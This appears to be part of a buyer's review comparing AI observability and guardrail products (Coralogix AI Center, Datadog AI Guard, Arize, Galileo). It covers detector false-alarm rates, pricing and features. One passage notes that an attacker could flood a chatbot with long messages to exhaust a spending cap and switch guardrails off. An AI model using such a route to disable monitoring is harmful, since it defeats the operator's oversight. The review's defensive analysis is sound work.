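About five of every six alarms would be false. If this detector were used as an evaluation, employees would have to read 4,950 good exchanges, and a guardrail with the same error rates would interrupt that many. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would cut the false alarms to 495, and about 66% of the alarms would then be real.

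Using several guardrails together wrongly blocks more good prompts. If three checks each wrongly block 5% of good prompts, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they block about 14%. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real problems, and Coralogix has published nothing that would help a customer predict the trade-off.

Customers therefore have to measure it on their own traffic. Coralogix advises starting in detect-only mode and counting false positives from the first day, because companies switch off injection filters that block legitimate questions. The library's documentation doesn't describe such a mode, but customers can first run the prebuilt guardrail policies as evaluations, which has much the same effect. An employee could then read 200 flagged exchanges and work out what share were real problems.

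Missed problems are much harder to count. In the example above, the 50 misses are scattered among 94,100 unflagged exchanges, so an employee reading at random would have to read about 1,900 to find one. Complaints and users' ratings may uncover some misses sooner, but a shopper who believes she has ninety days to return her boots has no reason to complain until the shop refuses them.

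## What does it cost, and how does it compare with rival products?

Recording the boots exchange costs almost nothing. Coralogix bills AI spans as ordinary trace data and doesn't charge extra for AI Center's dashboards. Its *Fair, fixed pricing for all* lists trace data at $0.16 per gigabyte. If each trace took up 50 kilobytes, 100,000 exchanges would take up 5 gigabytes and cost 80 cents. Evaluations and guardrails cost far more, because Coralogix charges for the text they process.

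### The earlier formula

In May 2026, Coralogix's *AI Center pricing* gave a simple formula for evaluations and guardrails:

units = tokens × enabled policies ÷ 1,000,000

An application that processed 10 million tokens with five evaluators would therefore use 10,000,000 × 5 ÷ 1,000,000 = 50 units. Coralogix's price page lists a unit at $1.50, so the total would be $75. The page also lists AI at $1.50 per million tokens, counted once for each evaluator, which gives the same total. The company's blog post *Best AI observability tools* repeats the $1.50 rate.

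The cost depends heavily on the number of evaluators. The shop's 100,000 monthly exchanges, at 3,200 tokens each, come to 320 million tokens. At $1.50 per million tokens, one evaluator would cost $480 a month and five would cost $2,400. That is three times the $800 that the shop's model provider charges at list price for the conversations themselves. The $1.50 rate is lower than the $2 per million input tokens that the shop pays for its chatbot's model, but the shop would pay it for each evaluator.

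### The switch to AI Units

Since July 2026, Coralogix has billed evaluations and guardrails in AI Units. *AI Units pricing* sets the rate for both at 2.31 units per million input tokens and 13.85 per million output tokens. If each of the five evaluators reads all 10 million tokens, the input uses 10 × 5 × 2.31 = 115.5 AI Units.

The evaluators' own output also uses units. Ten million tokens is 3,125 exchanges the size of the one about boots. If each evaluator wrote a 50-token verdict on every exchange, the output would be about 780,000 tokens and use another 10.8 units, for a total of about 126.

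In its release notes, Coralogix called the change "a rename only" and said the calculation was unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with the May formula, which charged every token at the same rate and would have given 50 units. A copy of the documentation from 12 July, a week after the change, already lists the current rates for evaluations and guardrails. Coralogix may have changed the calculation between May and July and renamed the units afterwards, or the release note may be wrong.

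A higher unit count doesn't necessarily mean a higher bill, because old and new units may have different prices. Coralogix doesn't appear to have published a dollar price for an AI Unit. The 126 units would cost the same $75 as before if each were priced at about 59 cents.

On its price page in late November, Coralogix still advertised $1.50 per million tokens, as it had in June, and did not mention AI Units. It also invites customers there to "mix and match" logs, metrics, traces and AI, but according to its documentation, AI Units are in a separate pool and can't be exchanged for the others. Because the pricing is unclear, a buyer should get the price of an AI Unit in writing, along with an estimate based on its own traffic.

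The July documentation also shows that Coralogix charged the same rates for evaluations and guardrails as for GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model that other Coralogix features used. Coralogix may have just based its prices on that model's rates. But some of the checks may also run on the model, which would matter to a customer who chose AI Center because Coralogix trains its own evaluators.

### What happens at the limit

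Teams on the free plan get at most 100 AI Units a month, so the example above would exceed the allowance. Coralogix then blocks all AI features until the next month. Administrators on paid plans can set a monthly cap for their team that works the same way.

Guardrails are among the features that use AI Units, so a spending cap could apparently switch them off in the middle of a month. An attacker might cause this by flooding the chatbot with long messages. Coralogix doesn't explain how its guardrail library behaves once a team reaches its cap, so a customer that relies on guardrails should test this before setting a cap.

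### Datadog

Datadog is the closest rival, since it also sells general monitoring and keeps AI traces with the rest of a customer's telemetry. Its product for AI applications is Agent Observability, formerly called LLM Observability. A separate security product, AI Guard, does the blocking.

| | Coralogix AI Center | Datadog |
|---|---|---|
| Link to other telemetry | Same platform | Same platform |
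| Evaluators | 20 prebuilt policies, plus custom ones | 15 editable templates, plus custom ones |
| Blocking | Prompt injection, PII, toxicity and rules in plain language | Attacks, sensitive data and rules based on keywords or patterns |
| Charging | Per token, for each policy | Per model call, with a separate model for evaluations |
| Hosting | Coralogix's servers, with an archive in the customer's S3 storage | Datadog's servers |

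The two companies charge differently. Datadog bills by the number of LLM spans, each one a request to a model provider, according to its *Agent Observability*. A long prompt costs no more than a short one, but an agent that calls a model 20 times to finish a task produces 20 billable spans. Wyse's *Datadog LLM Observability* (2026), a third-party listing, lists a free allowance of 40,000 spans a month and a paid plan from $240 for 100,000.

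At that price, Datadog would charge the shop $240 for its 100,000 exchanges. The shop would presumably also pay a model provider for the scoring, since Datadog's *LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluator Templates* says customers choose the model and the provider account it runs on. Running five evaluators on the chatbot's own model would take 1.6 billion input tokens at $2 per million, which is $3,200. A model at a tenth of the price would reduce that to $320. Depending on the model, Datadog could cost the shop much less than the $2,400 at Coralogix's advertised rate, or more.

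Datadog's AI Guard checks prompts, answers and tool calls while the application runs. A fast classifier screens each conversation and passes anything suspicious to a large language model. Datadog's *AI Guard* gives a typical delay of under 100 milliseconds for text. Coralogix has no equivalent figure, and the 2024 average that Aporia reported was more than three times as long.

Datadog also documents some practical details better than Coralogix. By default, AI Guard only monitors, so a customer can count false alarms before turning on blocking. Each organisation can send 700 requests a minute. Above that limit, the automatic integrations let traffic through unchecked, while direct calls to the library raise an error that the developer must handle. Datadog runs all the checks in the United States, even for customers whose other Datadog data is stored elsewhere, which could rule the product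 out for some European companies.

Neither product has a prebuilt guardrail that would stop the chatbot from promising ninety days. AI Guard's eleven attack categories cover threats such as stolen credentials and hidden instructions, and its custom rules match only keywords or patterns. Coralogix has an advantage in theory, because the shop could try to check for such promises with a custom guardrail.

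AI Guard is also quite new. Datadog's *Get Started with AI Guard* still described it as a preview in April 2026. Bordeau, Mola and colleagues later announced "Limited Availability" in *Protect agentic AI applications with Datadog AI Guard*. By November, only the version for coding agents was labeled a preview. Datadog's documentation gives no price for AI Guard, and the company's *AI Credits*, which pay for its own AI assistants, don't cover it.

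### Arize, now part of Dynatrace

Arize, like Aporia, began as a specialist in monitoring AI models. Dynatrace agreed in August to buy it for $915 million, about 18 times the estimated price of Aporia (Dynatrace, 2026). The deal had closed by 2 October (Daws, 2026, *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability*).

Arize's commercial product, Arize AX, is a hosted service that records how agents carry out a task and which tools they call. CRN's *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition* explains that it measures hallucination rates and the correctness of answers. Arize AX uses OpenTelemetry and OpenInference, a related set of conventions. It is strongest in development, where a team can compare versions of an application before release, while AI Center concentrates on traffic from applications already in use. Dynatrace's announcement describes detecting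 and measuring problems but doesn't mention blocking them or give prices for Arize's products.

Dynatrace plans to connect Arize's evaluations with its own data on applications, infrastructure and business results, but most of that work is still to be done. Until it is finished, a customer who wants to trace a wrong answer back to a slow database may have to work in two products, whereas Coralogix already lets customers do this in one.

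### Galileo, now part of Splunk

Cisco, which owns Splunk, announced its purchase of Galileo in April 2026 and has since completed it. Splunk describes Galileo as "now Splunk Agent Observability", so Galileo is no longer a separate brand and its technology is the basis of Splunk's product.

Galileo resembles AI Center more than Arize does, because it combines evaluation with guardrails that act during the exchange. Techzine's *Cisco strengthens AI observability by acquiring Galileo* says Galileo monitors hallucinations, bias, security risks and costs, among other things. Splunk says Galileo can guard an agent's actions across all of a customer's traffic. Splunk is also adding Galileo's features to its wider monitoring platform, which would give Galileo the same link to general telemetry that Coralogix and Datadog have. Splunk's announcement doesn't include a price, an accuracy figure or self-hosting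 terms.

### Other options

Grafana Labs, best known for its open-source dashboards, sells a similar service in its cloud, covering tool use, evaluations and guardrails. Grafana Labs' *AI Observability is now Agent Observability* (2026) announced the new name in July and listed what customers had to update: software packages, permissions, dashboards and alerts. Datadog, Splunk and Grafana now all sell products called Agent Observability, so buyers have to check which company's documentation they are reading.

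Dynatrace charges for general monitoring by usage, with separate charges for ingesting, storing and searching some kinds of data. Coralogix doesn't charge for searches. Dynatrace also lists "AI Units" at $0.10, but these are unrelated to Coralogix's AI Units, so the price can't be used to estimate what an evaluation in AI Center costs.

A company that can't send conversations to an outside vendor can run Phoenix, Arize's open-source tool for tracing and evaluation, on its own servers. Phoenix has no per-token or per-span charge, but the company needs engineers to maintain it and a model for scoring. If that model runs on an outside provider's servers, the conversations still go to an outside company. The company would also need separate software for blocking, such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails.

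### Was AI Center first, or different?

In 2025, Coralogix claimed that AI Center was the first "cross-stack" platform and that it differed from rivals by examining the content of prompts and answers. "Cross-stack" has no agreed definition. If it means keeping AI data and ordinary telemetry in the same product, Datadog did so earlier. Wyse's *Datadog LLM Observability review* (2026) dates Datadog's product to 2024, at least two and a half months before AI Center's launch. Coralogix added some of AI Center's links to other telemetry more than a year after that launch.

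The claim about content is even weaker. By March 2025, Datadog's product already checked prompts and answers for problems such as toxicity and prompt injection. Arize offered evaluations for hallucinations, and Galileo had released small models for scoring answers and a product that screened answers in real time. AI Center launched without blocking, so it was behind Galileo in that respect.

It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that Coralogix was early to recognise that companies would want AI evaluation inside their general monitoring software. It bought a specialist in AI evaluation 16 months before Cisco announced the Galileo deal and 20 months before Dynatrace agreed to buy Arize. Its larger competitors have since reached the same conclusion, so combining the two no longer sets AI Center apart.

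### Which buyer does each product suit?

For most companies, the monitoring software they already use will probably matter more than the list of evaluators. AI Center makes the most sense for an existing Coralogix customer that wants ready-made checks without choosing and paying for a separate scoring model. It suits applications with short prompts and a few important policies, because long prompts and many policies multiply the bill. A company that uses another platform would have to move much of its telemetry to get the full benefit. Coralogix concedes on its blog that engineers used to another vendor's query language would need retraining.

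Datadog is the natural choice for its existing customers, especially those with long prompts or agents that can take risky actions. Splunk's product is likely to appeal to companies that already buy from Cisco and want guardrails as well as evaluations. Arize suits teams still building and testing their applications, while Phoenix is a better fit for teams that must keep data on their own servers.

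These recommendations are based on features and prices, not performance. Nobody appears to have tested AI Center, Datadog, Arize and Galileo on the same exchanges and compared their detection rates, false alarms and delays. There is also no like-for-like comparison of total cost, and the worked examples above depend on assumptions about prompt length and model choice.

A buyer can run its own small test. An OpenTelemetry Collector can send copies of the same spans to more than one product, so the shop could try two for a month and have an employee judge a sample of the exchanges that the products rate differently. The shop would first need to prepare its application for each product. For example, Datadog's hallucination check runs only if the shop marks which part of the prompt is the customer's question and which part is the returns policy.
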